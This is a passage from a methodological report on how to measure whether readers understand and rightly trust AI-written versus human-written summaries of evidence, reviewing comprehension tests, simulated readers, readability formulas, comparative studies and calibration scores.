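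Open answers show the most about a reader's situation model if readers make an effort. Guidroz and colleagues tried them in a pilot with paid survey participants, and many answers were too short to be useful. Interviews would probably work better. The ministry could give all 400 officials a multiple-choice test with some applied problems and ask 30 of them to explain the review aloud. The markers wouldn't know which version each person had read.

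### Guessing and questions that are too easy

Some people will answer correctly without having learned anything from the text. The most direct way to measure this is to give the questions to a group that reads neither version. Suppose such a group of officials scores 5.5 out of 10, while readers of the human-only and AI-assisted reviews score 6 and 7 as before. The gap between the versions is still one point, but the AI-assisted review raised scores by 1.5 points, three times the 0.5-point gain from the human-only review.

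Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, used this idea to test the questions themselves. Six people answered questions on German news texts, first without the text and then with it. Seeing the text raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on questions written by people, 26 on GPT-4's and 19 on Llama 2's, an older open model. The answers to the models' questions were easier to guess, often because the questions were about widely known events. Answers to questions about what the text itself says were harder to guess.

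The same six people gave GPT-4's questions more top ratings than the human-written ones. They seem to have paid more attention to whether a question had a clear answer than to whether anyone needed the text to find it. So an expert's approval of a test is a poor substitute for trying it on people who have not read the text.

A traditional formula corrects each score for guessing:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (options per question − 1)

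On a test of 20 four-option questions, a reader with 14 right and 6 wrong gets a score, corrected for guessing, of 14 − 6/3 = 12. Someone who knew 12 answers and guessed the other eight would get two of those right on average, for a total of 14. But this assumes blind guessing. A reader who can rule out two options will guess right more often than the formula assumes, and one who is misled by a well-made wrong option isn't guessing.

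Guessing affects both groups in a randomized study, but it still shrinks the difference between them. If one group knows 50% of the answers and the other 60%, and everyone guesses the rest from four options, they will score 62.5% and 70%. An "I don't know" option reduces guessing but creates another problem, because bolder readers still guess and pick up extra marks. A confidently written text might make its readers bolder. Researchers should therefore report "don't know" answers separately from wrong ones. (Questions about confidence come in a later section.)

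A test can also be too easy to show a difference. This problem, called a ceiling effect, probably contributed to the small gain in the brain MRI trial by Chan and colleagues, where average scores were 9.0 and 9.8 out of 12. Many readers of the AI summaries got full marks, so the test could not measure any further understanding. A pilot should reveal questions that nearly everyone gets right in time to replace them. Questions that nearly everyone gets wrong are equally useless for comparing versions.

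### Looking back at the text and testing later

Researchers must also decide whether readers may consult the text while they answer. Guidroz and colleagues tested both options in their main experiment, with 4,563 participants. When readers could consult the text, simplifying it raised accuracy from 44.3% to 48.2%. Taking the text away lowered scores by up to about 9 percentage points, but the gain stayed at about 4 points.

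The passages in that experiment were short because an earlier pilot had shown that long texts can turn an open-book test into a search exercise. An official who finds the right number in a 60-page review within two minutes has shown that the review is easy to navigate, not that they understood it. Whether readers can consult the document during the test should depend on how they will use it. Officials usually have the review on their screen, whereas patients may have to remember what a letter said while standing in a pharmacy.

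People also forget what they read, so a version that does better after five minutes may have no advantage after a month. Guidroz and colleagues did not test this. The ministry could retest officials two weeks later, when some of them have to make a decision. But answering questions helps people remember the answers, so it would be better to test half of each group immediately and the other half only after two weeks.

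### Measuring gain from before to after

Another design tests the same people before and after reading. The simplest measure is the raw gain, the score after minus the score before. But somebody who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, so researchers often divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (after − before) ÷ (maximum − before)

A reader whose score rises from 40% to 70% has a normalised gain of (70 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.5, which means they gained half of the points still available. A reader who goes from 80% to 90% has the same normalised gain, with a third of the raw gain. The physicist Richard Hake popularised the measure in 1998 in a survey of physics courses.

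Hake's g works poorly for readers who score near the top of the scale beforehand. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) notes that g ranges from minus infinity to 1 and does not work for anyone who starts with a perfect score. On a six-question test, a reader who drops from five right to four gets −1, while one who drops from one right to none gets −0.2. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) describes two ways to calculate g for a group, either from the group's average scores or by averaging each person's gain, and the two can give different results.

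Testing people beforehand shows what each person already knew, which makes comparisons more precise. But it also alerts them to what to look for. An official who has just got a question about absence wrong will read the paragraph on absence with unusual care.

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) applies this design to science news. It measures the raw gain on six multiple-choice questions and uses the normalised gain as a check. A language model writes two true-or-false questions, two on stated facts and two that require an inference, all from the abstract of the scientific paper. Every question includes the option "I do not know", which is scored as wrong, and readers can't go back to the text.

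Their first experiment covered 30 research topics, each available as a professional news article, the paper's abstract, and a post or thread from X. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates each read ten topics in each format, and the researchers rotated the formats between groups so that every topic appeared in all three.

| | News article | Abstract | Post or thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before reading | 22% | 21% | 22% |
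| Score after reading | 80% | 75% | 49% |
| Raw gain (points) | 59 | 54 | 27 |
| Reading time (seconds) | 168 | 92 | 36 |

The posts were almost certain to do poorly because the questions came from the abstract, which contained every answer, while a short post could hold only some of them. For the same reason, it is impressive that students scored about as well with the news articles as with the abstracts (chance could explain the difference). But they spent nearly twice as long on the news articles, and readers without scientific training might have struggled more with the abstracts.

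The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Someone who guessed at every question would average 33%, but the students began at about 22% because they often chose "I do not know". If they had started guessing after reading, their scores would have risen by about 12 points without any learning.

The second experiment compared articles from two AI systems on 20 topics. Both systems used the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One had the model draft an article and then edit it. The other used a version of the model trained further on articles that had done well with a simulated reader. Across 640 readings, paid online participants scored 85.5% after reading the draft-and-edit articles and 88.1% after reading those from the further-trained model. The normalised gains were 0.72 and 0.78, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The raw gains, 44.6 and 45.7 points, did not differ reliably.

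So the paper showed no clear improvement on its main metric, and its positive result rests on the measure it introduced as a check. The size of the gap also depends on how the gain is calculated. The normalised gain was undefined for 62 of the 640 readings, because those readers had answered everything correctly before reading. Calculating the gains from the average scores instead gives 0.75 and 0.79, which narrows the gap by a third. The specially trained model probably helped readers a little, since scores after reading also favoured it. In a separate comparison, people preferred its articles 87% of the time, which would suggest a far bigger improvement than the test found.

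Neither experiment compared AI writing with human writing, since the first used only human-written texts and the second only AI-written ones. The method would suit such a comparison well, with questions drawn from the full paper and a group that reads nothing.

### Simulated readers

Human readers are expensive, so Soós and colleagues also built a simulated reader from a language model, GPT-4o mini. It first answers the questions from background knowledge, then reads the article, writes a short note of what a reader might remember, and answers again from the note alone. It plays five types of reader, such as one who often abstains and one who guesses confidently, in the proportions the researchers saw among their students. The model gives a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and the program uses those probabilities to draw an answer at random.

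These complications are necessary because a language model otherwise answers far more questions correctly than human readers do. Of the human answers used as the benchmark, 35% were right and 24% were "I do not know". A model that answered directly was right 92% of the time and never abstained. Telling it to play different types of reader lowered its accuracy only to 90%, and making it rely on notes lowered it to 78%. With every component in place, the simulator got 39% right and abstained on 30%.

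That looks close, but the researchers had tuned the simulator to answers from this same study. In the second experiment, the simulator correctly ranked the specially trained model higher overall but estimated the normalised gains at 0.33 and 0.38, about half the human figures. It also predicted poorly on which topics people would learn more. Soós and colleagues recommend using it to sort drafts before a human test, not to replace the test.

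Balog and Bakken found similar problems with far more data, about 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils got 69% of the questions right. Six language models told to answer like a typical ten- or eleven-year-old got between 96% and 99% right, and the most capable models were the least realistic. When the researchers let the models keep only four facts from each text, the gap between models and pupils shrank from nearly 30 percentage points to between 3 and 13.

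A model can match people's average score without matching which questions they find difficult. When Balog and Bakken compared two halves of the real pupils, question difficulty in the two halves matched closely (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). The best simulation reached 0.46. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because a true-or-false question is easier to guess than a select-all question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an earlier study of language learners in which prompts that weakened a model lowered its score but did not reliably reproduce the learners' mistakes.

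This is a serious limitation when comparing two texts, because the test is meant to find out where people go wrong. Models are more useful for checking the test itself. Säuberli and Clematide had GPT-4 answer their questions with and without the text, and its estimates of how much the text helped were close to those from people. The ministry could use a model this way to find guessable questions before paying any readers.

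### Readability formulas

Readability formulas are cheaper still. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the years of American schooling that a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Tutoring cut persistent absence by a fifth" has seven words and twelve syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 7.4. "Tutoring raised persistent absence by a fifth" gets the same grade, although it reverses the finding. The seven words in random order would also get the same grade.

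Readability formulas don't even track how easy people find a text very well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached 0.37. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this was a very serious lung disease. People found the summary easy, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above because they count long words and don't account for the explanation.

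Five language models did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56, but they were predicting ratings, which measure perceived understanding. Models may be worse at predicting how smoothly people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) recorded adults' eye movements and found that formulas, commercial systems and leading language models all predicted reading ease poorly.

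Comprehension scores also provide little evidence that readability formulas predict understanding. Across the nine machine simplifiers in Agrawal and Carpuat's study, the correlation between Flesch-Kincaid grades and comprehension was 0.13, though nine systems are too few for a precise estimate. The ministry should not use a formula to decide which review its officials will understand better, though an editor can still use one to find sentences that are too long.

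## AI summaries against human summaries: ratings and test scores

Plain-language versions nearly always do better than the technical original, whether a person or an AI writes them. The result is harder to predict when an AI text is compared with a human text that was also written for the public. Several experiments have made this comparison, mostly with plain-language summaries, which are short accounts of technical documents for people without training in the field. Their results conflict on which version readers understand better, and differences in method explain a good part of the conflict.

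### Assessors who preferred ChatGPT

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, requires each review to include a plain-language summary. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compares the published summaries of 18 recent reviews with summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote from the same reviews' abstracts. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a long prompt based on Cochrane's writing guidance and did not edit its output. Thirteen assessors judged the summaries without knowing which ones ChatGPT-4o had written.

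Assessors rated ChatGPT's summaries higher than the human ones on every measure. On scales from 1 to 10, ChatGPT's median scores were 9 for information, 9 for level of detail and 10 for readability, while the human summaries scored 8 on all three. Assessors considered ChatGPT's text good enough to submit in 64% of cases and the human text in 36%. The low figure for the human text is odd, because Cochrane had already published all 18 human summaries. Either the assessors were stricter than Cochrane's editors, or many published summaries are not very good. The human summaries are still a realistic comparison because they are what the public gets.

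The assessors' attitudes to AI probably had little influence, because they recognized ChatGPT's text only 20% of the time and took it for human writing 57% of the time. By contrast, the doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study identified the author in about 90% of cases.

The choice of assessors is a bigger weakness. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who also co-wrote the paper, supplied half of the assessments, so the result depends heavily on their taste. The 11 lay assessors came from personal networks and social media. Two of the assessors had also commented on trial summaries while the researchers were refining the prompt, and the human authors had no such feedback.

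The Cochrane members also filled in a ten-item checklist. They judged that 94% of ChatGPT's summaries reported the results well enough, compared with 61% of the human ones, and that 64% described the limits of the evidence well enough, compared with 36%. No item specifically covered the accuracy of the claims. The study shows that people approved of ChatGPT's summaries, but nobody answered questions about the content, so it doesn't show what they learned.

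### Similar ratings and lower scores

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected both ratings and test scores. They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a human plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six summaries of each. One prompt set no goal, four each stressed one of simplicity, informativeness, coherence and faithfulness to the source, and one stressed all four. The readers were 150 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, none with medical training.

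The human summaries and GPT-4's got similar ratings. Changing GPT-4's prompt made little difference to the ratings, and the summaries it was prompted to make simple were rated lowest for simplicity. But readers of the human summaries answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. Readability formulas would have predicted the opposite, because they scored all six AI versions as easier to read than the human one.

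The paper shows the gap only in a chart, without giving a number, but its size can be roughly estimated. Each version had about 190 complete readings. If scores on the three questions varied by about 30 percentage points from one reading to the next, a gap would need to be around 6 points to be statistically significant. The measured gap was therefore probably at least 6 points, or about a fifth of a question.

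The fairness of the test depends on how the questions were written. Meta's Llama 3 model wrote one question each on the motivation, methods and main results of every study, and the researchers checked them. They used Llama because GPT-4 might have favoured its own text. But the paper does not state which text Llama worked from. If it was the human summary, that summary would contain every answer, perhaps in the same words, while GPT-4 had seen only the abstract and might have left some out. If it was the abstract, the questions did not favour the human summary in this way, and the result is more impressive.

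The human summaries were also the shortest, and readers could look at the text while answering, so part of the human advantage may have come from answers being easier to find.

After the summary disappeared from the screen, participants wrote down what they remembered. Recall was slightly better for some AI versions, though chance could explain the difference. The paper's discussion section contradicts these results, stating that recall also favoured the human summaries. The recall score counts the words that a participant's answer shares with the summary, so it gives no credit for a good paraphrase.

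Some participants were careless. Guo and colleagues made a stricter subset by dropping everyone who failed an attention question or whose completion time fell outside the middle half, which left 34% of the readings. The time rule alone removes half of any sample, so this figure implies that about a third of the remainder failed the attention question. The comparison of human and AI summaries used all the readings, but careless answers would normally shrink a real difference, so they are unlikely to have created the difference it found.

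### Personalized summaries after a chat

ReLay, the study by Chan and colleagues discussed in the previous section, found the opposite with a newer model. Fifty people first read three Cochrane summaries written by human experts. Then, for three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions and read an AI summary that took those questions into account. Test scores averaged 9.83 out of 12 with the AI summaries and 9.03 with the human ones, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with AI and 13 scored lower. Readers also rated the AI summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about.

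This result is hard to use because the AI summaries had an advantage. The prompt included the test questions, required a summary from which a careful reader could deduce every correct answer, and told the model to avoid statements that would support the wrong options. The human writers did not know there would be a test. The questions did favor the human summaries in one way, since GPT-4o had to write questions that could be answered from the human summary alone, but seeing the questions in advance is the bigger advantage. That advantage alone could account for a gain of 0.80 points.

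Several other things changed at the same time. The AI summaries averaged 285 words and the human ones 398. The chat gave people extra time with the material and a chance to clear up confusion before they read the summary. The AI summaries always came last, so practice may have helped. Chan and colleagues argue against this explanation because scores jumped when people moved to the AI summaries and did not rise steadily across the three that followed. That is reasonable evidence that something about the new arrangement helped, but it does not show which part.

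Of 128 eligible people, 83 finished the first stage and only 50 finished every stage. This drop-out is also a concern, because people who persist through six medical texts may be unusually willing to work with a chatbot. It could not make one group stronger than the other, since everyone in the comparison read both kinds of summary.

Five people scored more than one point lower with AI. In one case, the chatbot described what health programmes in childcare usually include, although the review had found that these programmes had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The reader then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another reader asked only what certain terms meant and later missed questions about the treatment's results. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since these people started with very high scores, but the conversations show how a chat can lead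 a reader away from what the document says.

### Historical events and court opinions

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on summaries of historical events. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or in a GPT-4o summary of similar length. Readers of the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on five factual questions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the AI summary did better than about 68% of blog post readers.

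This experiment has the same flaw as ReLay, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the five questions and their answers before it wrote. They did this to make sure that both texts contained the facts and that the model didn't invent any, and they note that the answers were not all at the top of the AI text. Still, a writer given the questions in advance can state those five facts clearly and cut what surrounds them.

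The second experiment, with about 1,900 Americans, mostly avoids this problem. For its human texts, the researchers shortened Wikipedia articles on the same strike and on a 1968 student protest movement to the length of the AI summaries. GPT-4o wrote its summaries without seeing any questions. ChatGPT then proposed questions that readers could answer from any version, and the researchers picked three for each event. The advantage for AI was again 0.48 standard deviations. It appeared at all levels of education and income, whether or not people knew AI had written the text, and even when the researchers gave the AI summary a conservative or liberal slant.

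This is the strongest evidence that AI text can teach people more than human text on the same subject, but it has limits. It covers only two events, which is a small sample of documents. ChatGPT identified the shared facts from four texts, three of which were AI versions, so the questions may concern facts that stand out more in AI summaries than in Wikipedia. A shortened encyclopedia article can also be choppier than text written to that length. The test covered facts that readers had seen minutes earlier, so it measured the textbase and not the situation model.

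*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar advantage in law, from a July 2023 experiment with the original GPT-4. The 120 participants each read summaries of five US Supreme Court cases. For each case, they were randomly shown either a summary by legal professionals from Justia or a GPT-4 summary aimed at 12- to 13-year-olds. Nearly everyone could name the area of law, so that question could not separate the versions. Readers correctly identified which way the court had ruled about 80% of the time with the AI summary and about 69% with Justia's.

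The second question had only two possible answers, so correcting for guessing lowers 80% to 60% (80 − 20) and 69% to 38% (69 − 31). This doubles the gap from 11 points to 22. The true gap in understanding may be different because some readers will already have known the outcome of famous cases such as the 2022 abortion ruling.

Readers also rated the AI summaries as clearer and said they would be more likely to pass them on, and these differences were larger among people without a degree. Justia's summaries were fairly easy to improve on, since a readability formula put them at the level of university graduates. The prompt may also have helped, because it included an instruction for GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the majority's logic and conclusion. Persuasive text makes it obvious which side won, but careful readers should also trust it less.

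Two other experiments are often cited in this debate but fit it less well. In *From complexity to clarity* (2024), people who read simple texts about science written by GPT scored higher on comprehension than people who read complex texts from the journal PNAS. The clearest difference was in how accurately readers summarized the research in their own words. Language models marked the answers and may have given higher marks to those that echoed a language model's phrasing.

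Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, tested four tools on college-aged readers, using passages from the ACT, an American college entrance exam. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, report that skilled readers in this study understood less from an AI summary than from the original passage, perhaps because the summary left out important details. That is plausible, but the study compared the AI summary with the full text, not with a human summary. Exam questions can ask about any detail in a passage, so a human summary of the same length might have reduced skilled readers' comprehension just as much. The finding is a reason to avoid giving experts only a summary, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

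### Why the results differ

Five comparisons measured comprehension of an AI summary against a human text for general readers or a similar audience:

| Comparison | Human text | AI model | Version the questions may have favoured | Version with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Journals' plain-language summaries | GPT-4 | Human, if Llama worked from the human summary | Human |
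| Chan and colleagues | Cochrane summaries | GPT-5.2 | AI | AI |
| Karell and colleagues, first experiment | Expert blog post | GPT-4o | AI | AI |
| Karell and colleagues, second experiment | Shortened Wikipedia articles | GPT-4o | AI, slightly | AI |
| Ash and colleagues | Justia summaries | GPT-4 | AI, slightly | AI |

AI summaries won four of the five comparisons, but that count means little because the test may have given the winner some help each time. That help probably didn't decide every result. Karell and colleagues found the same AI advantage whether or not GPT-4o had seen the questions, though the human texts also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

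The age of the model may partly explain why the human summaries won in Guo and colleagues' study. GPT-4 was already two years old when they published, and OpenAI has since released many better models. But Ash and colleagues also used GPT-4, and in their study the AI summaries won. Nobody has tested the effect of model age directly by repeating one of these experiments with an old and a new model and the same human texts.

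The human texts differ at least as much as the models. The journal summaries that beat GPT-4 were short and written for lay readers, while Justia's were at graduate level and Wikipedia is meant for every kind of reader. This fits the studies of technical originals, where the gain from AI seemed to depend on how badly the human text suited its readers. ReLay is the exception, since Cochrane writes its summaries for the public, but the AI in that study had the test questions when it wrote its summaries.

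Length may help explain the results of the two medical studies, since the shorter version did better in both. In the study by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, assessors also complained in 14% of cases that a human summary was too detailed overall, but never said this of ChatGPT's summaries. But length cannot explain the result of the second history experiment, because the researchers had matched the summaries for length.

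ReLay did not test personalization as a separate cause. To do so, it would have needed at least two more groups, one that read an ordinary AI summary and one that used the chatbot and then read the human summary. Results from the second group would be especially useful to the ministry, which could keep its human-written review and let officials ask a chatbot about it.

Personalization may also reduce accuracy. In a separate automated check, Chan and colleagues scored how well medical literature supported the explanations that models added to their summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.64 without information about the reader and 0.51 with a reader profile. The other four models also scored lower with the profile. Each check used only five excerpts from the literature, so an unsupported explanation was not necessarily false.

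All of these experiments used AI-only summaries, while the ministry intends to have an analyst edit the draft. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial closer to the ministry's plan, in which researchers randomly assigned 465 adults in September 2025. The trial tests whether AI-assisted summaries are at least about as good as human ones, with comprehension, safety and trustworthiness among the outcomes. Because it has separate groups, it avoids ReLay's problem of a fixed order.

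### Whether ratings predict understanding

Ratings are much easier to collect than test scores, so it would be useful to know when they can replace them. The results of the two medical studies seem to conflict. In the data from Guo and colleagues, people who rated a summary higher on any of five qualities also scored higher on the test. In ReLay, ratings and scores were unrelated, with no correlation stronger than 0.08 in either direction.

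The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both are consistent with a weak positive link between ratings and scores. In the stricter subset of Guo and colleagues' data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score roughly 4 to 5 percentage points higher. If scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points, as assumed above, that is a correlation of about 0.12 to 0.16. With only 50 people, ReLay could easily have missed a link that weak. Its measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.35. A correlation of 0.15 would mean that ratings account for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

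Even this link between ratings and understanding may partly reflect the order of the tasks. In both studies, people answered the comprehension questions before rating the summaries, so those who struggled with the questions may have given lower ratings as a result. Ratings from readers who never take a test might track understanding less well. If the ministry wants to know how well ratings track understanding without this influence, it should ask for them before the test.

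Ratings that predict which readers understood more may not predict which version readers understand better, which is what the ministry needs to know. In Guo and colleagues' data, ratings tracked individual scores but did not reflect the difference in scores between the human and AI summaries. In ReLay, ratings did not track individual scores, but the version with higher ratings also had higher scores. The higher-rated version also had higher scores in the court-opinion experiment. In the science-news study by Soós and colleagues, readers strongly preferred one system's articles but learned at most slightly more from them. Four comparisons are too few to estimate how often ratings pick the right version, but they show that ratings can miss or exaggerate a difference in understanding.

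People's opinions of their own knowledge were an even worse guide to their scores. In Guo and colleagues' study, self-described experts got all three answers right in only 21% of their readings, compared with 53% for people who had never encountered the topic. Some of these "experts" may have been clicking through, since they tended to spend less time on the task. But people in ReLay who said they knew the topics well also tended to score lower, although the researchers tested so many links that this one could be due to chance.

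Ratings are still worth collecting, because an official who finds a review unpleasant may stop reading it, and a comprehension test that pays people to finish won't detect that problem. Ratings can also help filter out bad drafts, and an automated measure called QAEval could help with this too. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. It predicted readers' test scores about as well as the readers' own ratings did.

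To choose between two decent versions, though, the ministry needs test scores.

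## Measuring whether readers trust the right claims

An official who correctly repeats a false claim gets full marks on a comprehension test. To find out whether the official also believes the claim, researchers have to measure trust. Asking readers how much they trust the text can't show whether that trust is deserved.

### What a trust rating leaves out

CoSLR is an AI tool for systematic literature reviews. It drafts research questions, search terms and a final report, and a person has to approve its work at several points before it continues. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try it for about 15 minutes and then fill in a survey. They rated how much they trusted the tool's summaries and reports without additional human checking, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the average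 was 3.02. Nineteen people answered 1 or 2, 22 answered 3, and 22 answered 4 or 5.

Islam and colleagues see the last group as a calibration problem, because about a third of users say they would accept unchecked text. They may be right, but nobody measured how accurate the text was. If 99 claims in 100 were correct, the people who answered 1 or 2 may have trusted it too little, but if only 60 were correct, even a 3 might be too high. The question also covers everything the tool wrote, so someone who trusts its summaries of single papers but not its overall conclusions can't say so.

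The answers also report only what people intended to do. The researchers did not observe whether anyone checked anything, and nobody completed a full review. People who trusted the output more also tended to expect the tool to save more time (a correlation of 0.30). Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI.

Fluent text can raise trust ratings whether or not it is accurate. For *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults in the radiology waiting area of a German hospital. Half read a technical report on an invented brain scan, and half read a version that GPT-4o had simplified. Nobody told them that AI was involved, so the ratings reflect the text and not an AI label (a later section covers the effects of labels).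 On a five-point scale for tone and trust, the simplified version averaged 4.03 and the original 2.83.

Although two experienced radiologists had reviewed the simplified version, it contained three statements that the original did not support: that the tumour was causing the patient's headache, that the brain's blood supply was normal, and that a thickened sinus lining was a mild chronic inflammation. Horr and colleagues warn that the higher ratings may partly reflect how easy the text was to read, and that the ratings do not show the extra trust was warranted. To test whether it was, they would have had to ask readers how likely it was that the tumour caused the headache. Their scale also combined trustworthiness, respectful language and how uncertain people felt afterwards, so part of the increase may not reflect greater belief in the claims.

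A better scale would not solve this problem. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, describes a validated three-question trust scale called S-TIAS. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The ministry could use such a scale to see whether officials' trust falls after a bad review. But an official who believes only the true claims can get the same high score as one who believes everything.

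### Asking about each claim

Researchers have to ask about individual claims because a reader may be right to believe one and doubt another, even in the same sentence. They start by splitting the text into statements that can each be true or false on their own. For example, they would split "Tutoring cut persistent absence from 10% to 8%, mostly among older pupils" into the claim that tutoring cut absence by that amount and the claim that most of the reduction was among older pupils. They leave out recommendations, which have no correct answer to compare readers' judgments with. They should also leave out claims that nobody would doubt, because these make readers look more discerning than they are.

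Two checkers then compare each claim with the underlying studies, separately and without knowing which version the claim came from. They discuss their disagreements and drop any claim they can't settle. They need to agree in advance on what "true" means, because a review can report a study correctly when the study itself is wrong. For comparing two reviews, it is more practical to count a claim as true if the cited study supports it, as long as readers are asked to judge claims by the same standard.

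After reading, each official sees the claims one at a time and states how likely each is to be correct, from 0% to 100%. This question must be separate from the comprehension question, which asks whether the review made the claim. A percentage works better than a rating from 1 to 5 because researchers can compare it with how often such claims are right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a five-point scale to measure people's confidence in an AI's medical answers. Participants who saw the answers without any uncertainty cues averaged 4.20 for right answers and 2.80 for wrong ones. They could evidently tell the two apart to some degree, but researchers can't determine from a five-point scale whether 4.20 was too high.

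Some claims are easy to believe or doubt without reading anything, so a group of officials who read neither version should rate the claims too. Such a group also helps to detect comprehension questions that people can answer by guessing.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the officials read an AI-written memo that makes 20 claims, 16 of which are true. Amira gives every claim a 0.9 probability of being true. Ben gives each true claim 0.95 and each false one 0.3.

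The simplest measure is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of claims that are true

Amira's overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Ben's average confidence is 0.82, so his overconfidence is only 0.02. But Ben trusts the true claims too little and the false ones too much, and these errors mostly cancel out in the average.

Expected calibration error prevents some of this cancelling. Researchers sort the claims into groups by confidence, for example all those between 0.9 and 1. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of claims that are true, ignoring its direction, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

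expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group × |average confidence − share true|)

Amira's answers all fall into one group, with a gap of 0.10. Ben's fall into two: 16 claims at 0.95, all true (a gap of 0.05), and four at 0.3, all false (a gap of 0.30). His error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, the same as Amira's, although only he separated the false claims from the true ones.

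The Brier score does separate them. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = sum of (probability − truth)² ÷ number of claims

Lower scores are better. Amira's score is (16 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.17, and Ben's is (16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.02. The score also rewards readers for reporting their true confidence. A reader who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they answer 0.7 and 0.30 if they answer 1.

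Researchers measure discrimination by itself with the area under the curve, or AUC. They pair every true claim with every false one and count how often the true claim received more confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the true claim got more confidence + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is the average for random answers. The AI memo has 16 × 4 = 64 pairs. Ben gets all of them right and scores 1, while Amira ties on all of them and scores 0.5. If Ben had given one of the false claims 0.95, his AUC would have fallen to 0.875. When a memo contains only four false claims, the answer to one of them can change the AUC a lot.

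Good discrimination is useful even when the probabilities are off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that if an AI agent's confidence ranks its answers correctly, people can check the least certain ones first. An official with time to look up five of the memo's claims could do the same. Ben would find all four errors by starting with the claims he trusts least, while Amira would have to pick at random and find one on average.

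### Texts with different error rates

Now suppose an analyst's memo on the same subject also makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true. Amira again gives everything 0.9.

| | AI memo, Amira | AI memo, Ben | Human memo, Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
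| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the human memo, Amira is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is about half what it was, but she still cannot tell a false claim from a true one. Her scores improved only because the human memo had fewer errors. A study that reported only calibration or Brier scores might wrongly conclude that human writing helps officials judge claims.

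Researchers can avoid this by giving both memos the same number and kinds of false claims. But if AI memos normally contain more errors, matching removes a difference that matters to the ministry. Readers who accept nine in ten false claims will come away with an average of 3.6 false beliefs from a memo with four errors, and 1.8 from a memo with two. The ministry therefore needs to measure separately how many errors each kind of memo normally contains and how well officials recognize a given set of errors.

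When matching is impossible, researchers should report average confidence in true and in false claims separately, along with the AUC. They can also compare each Brier score with that of a reader who knew only the share of true claims and gave that share as their confidence in every claim. Such a reader would score 0.16 on the AI memo and 0.09 on the human one. Amira did slightly worse than this on the AI memo and exactly as well on the human one, so she showed no knowledge of which claims were wrong in either memo.

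### Flags instead of probabilities

Some studies ask readers only to flag the claims they think are wrong. The hit rate is then the share of false claims that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims flagged by mistake. Both rise when a reader becomes more suspicious, so neither measures discrimination alone. A measure called d-prime combines them:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

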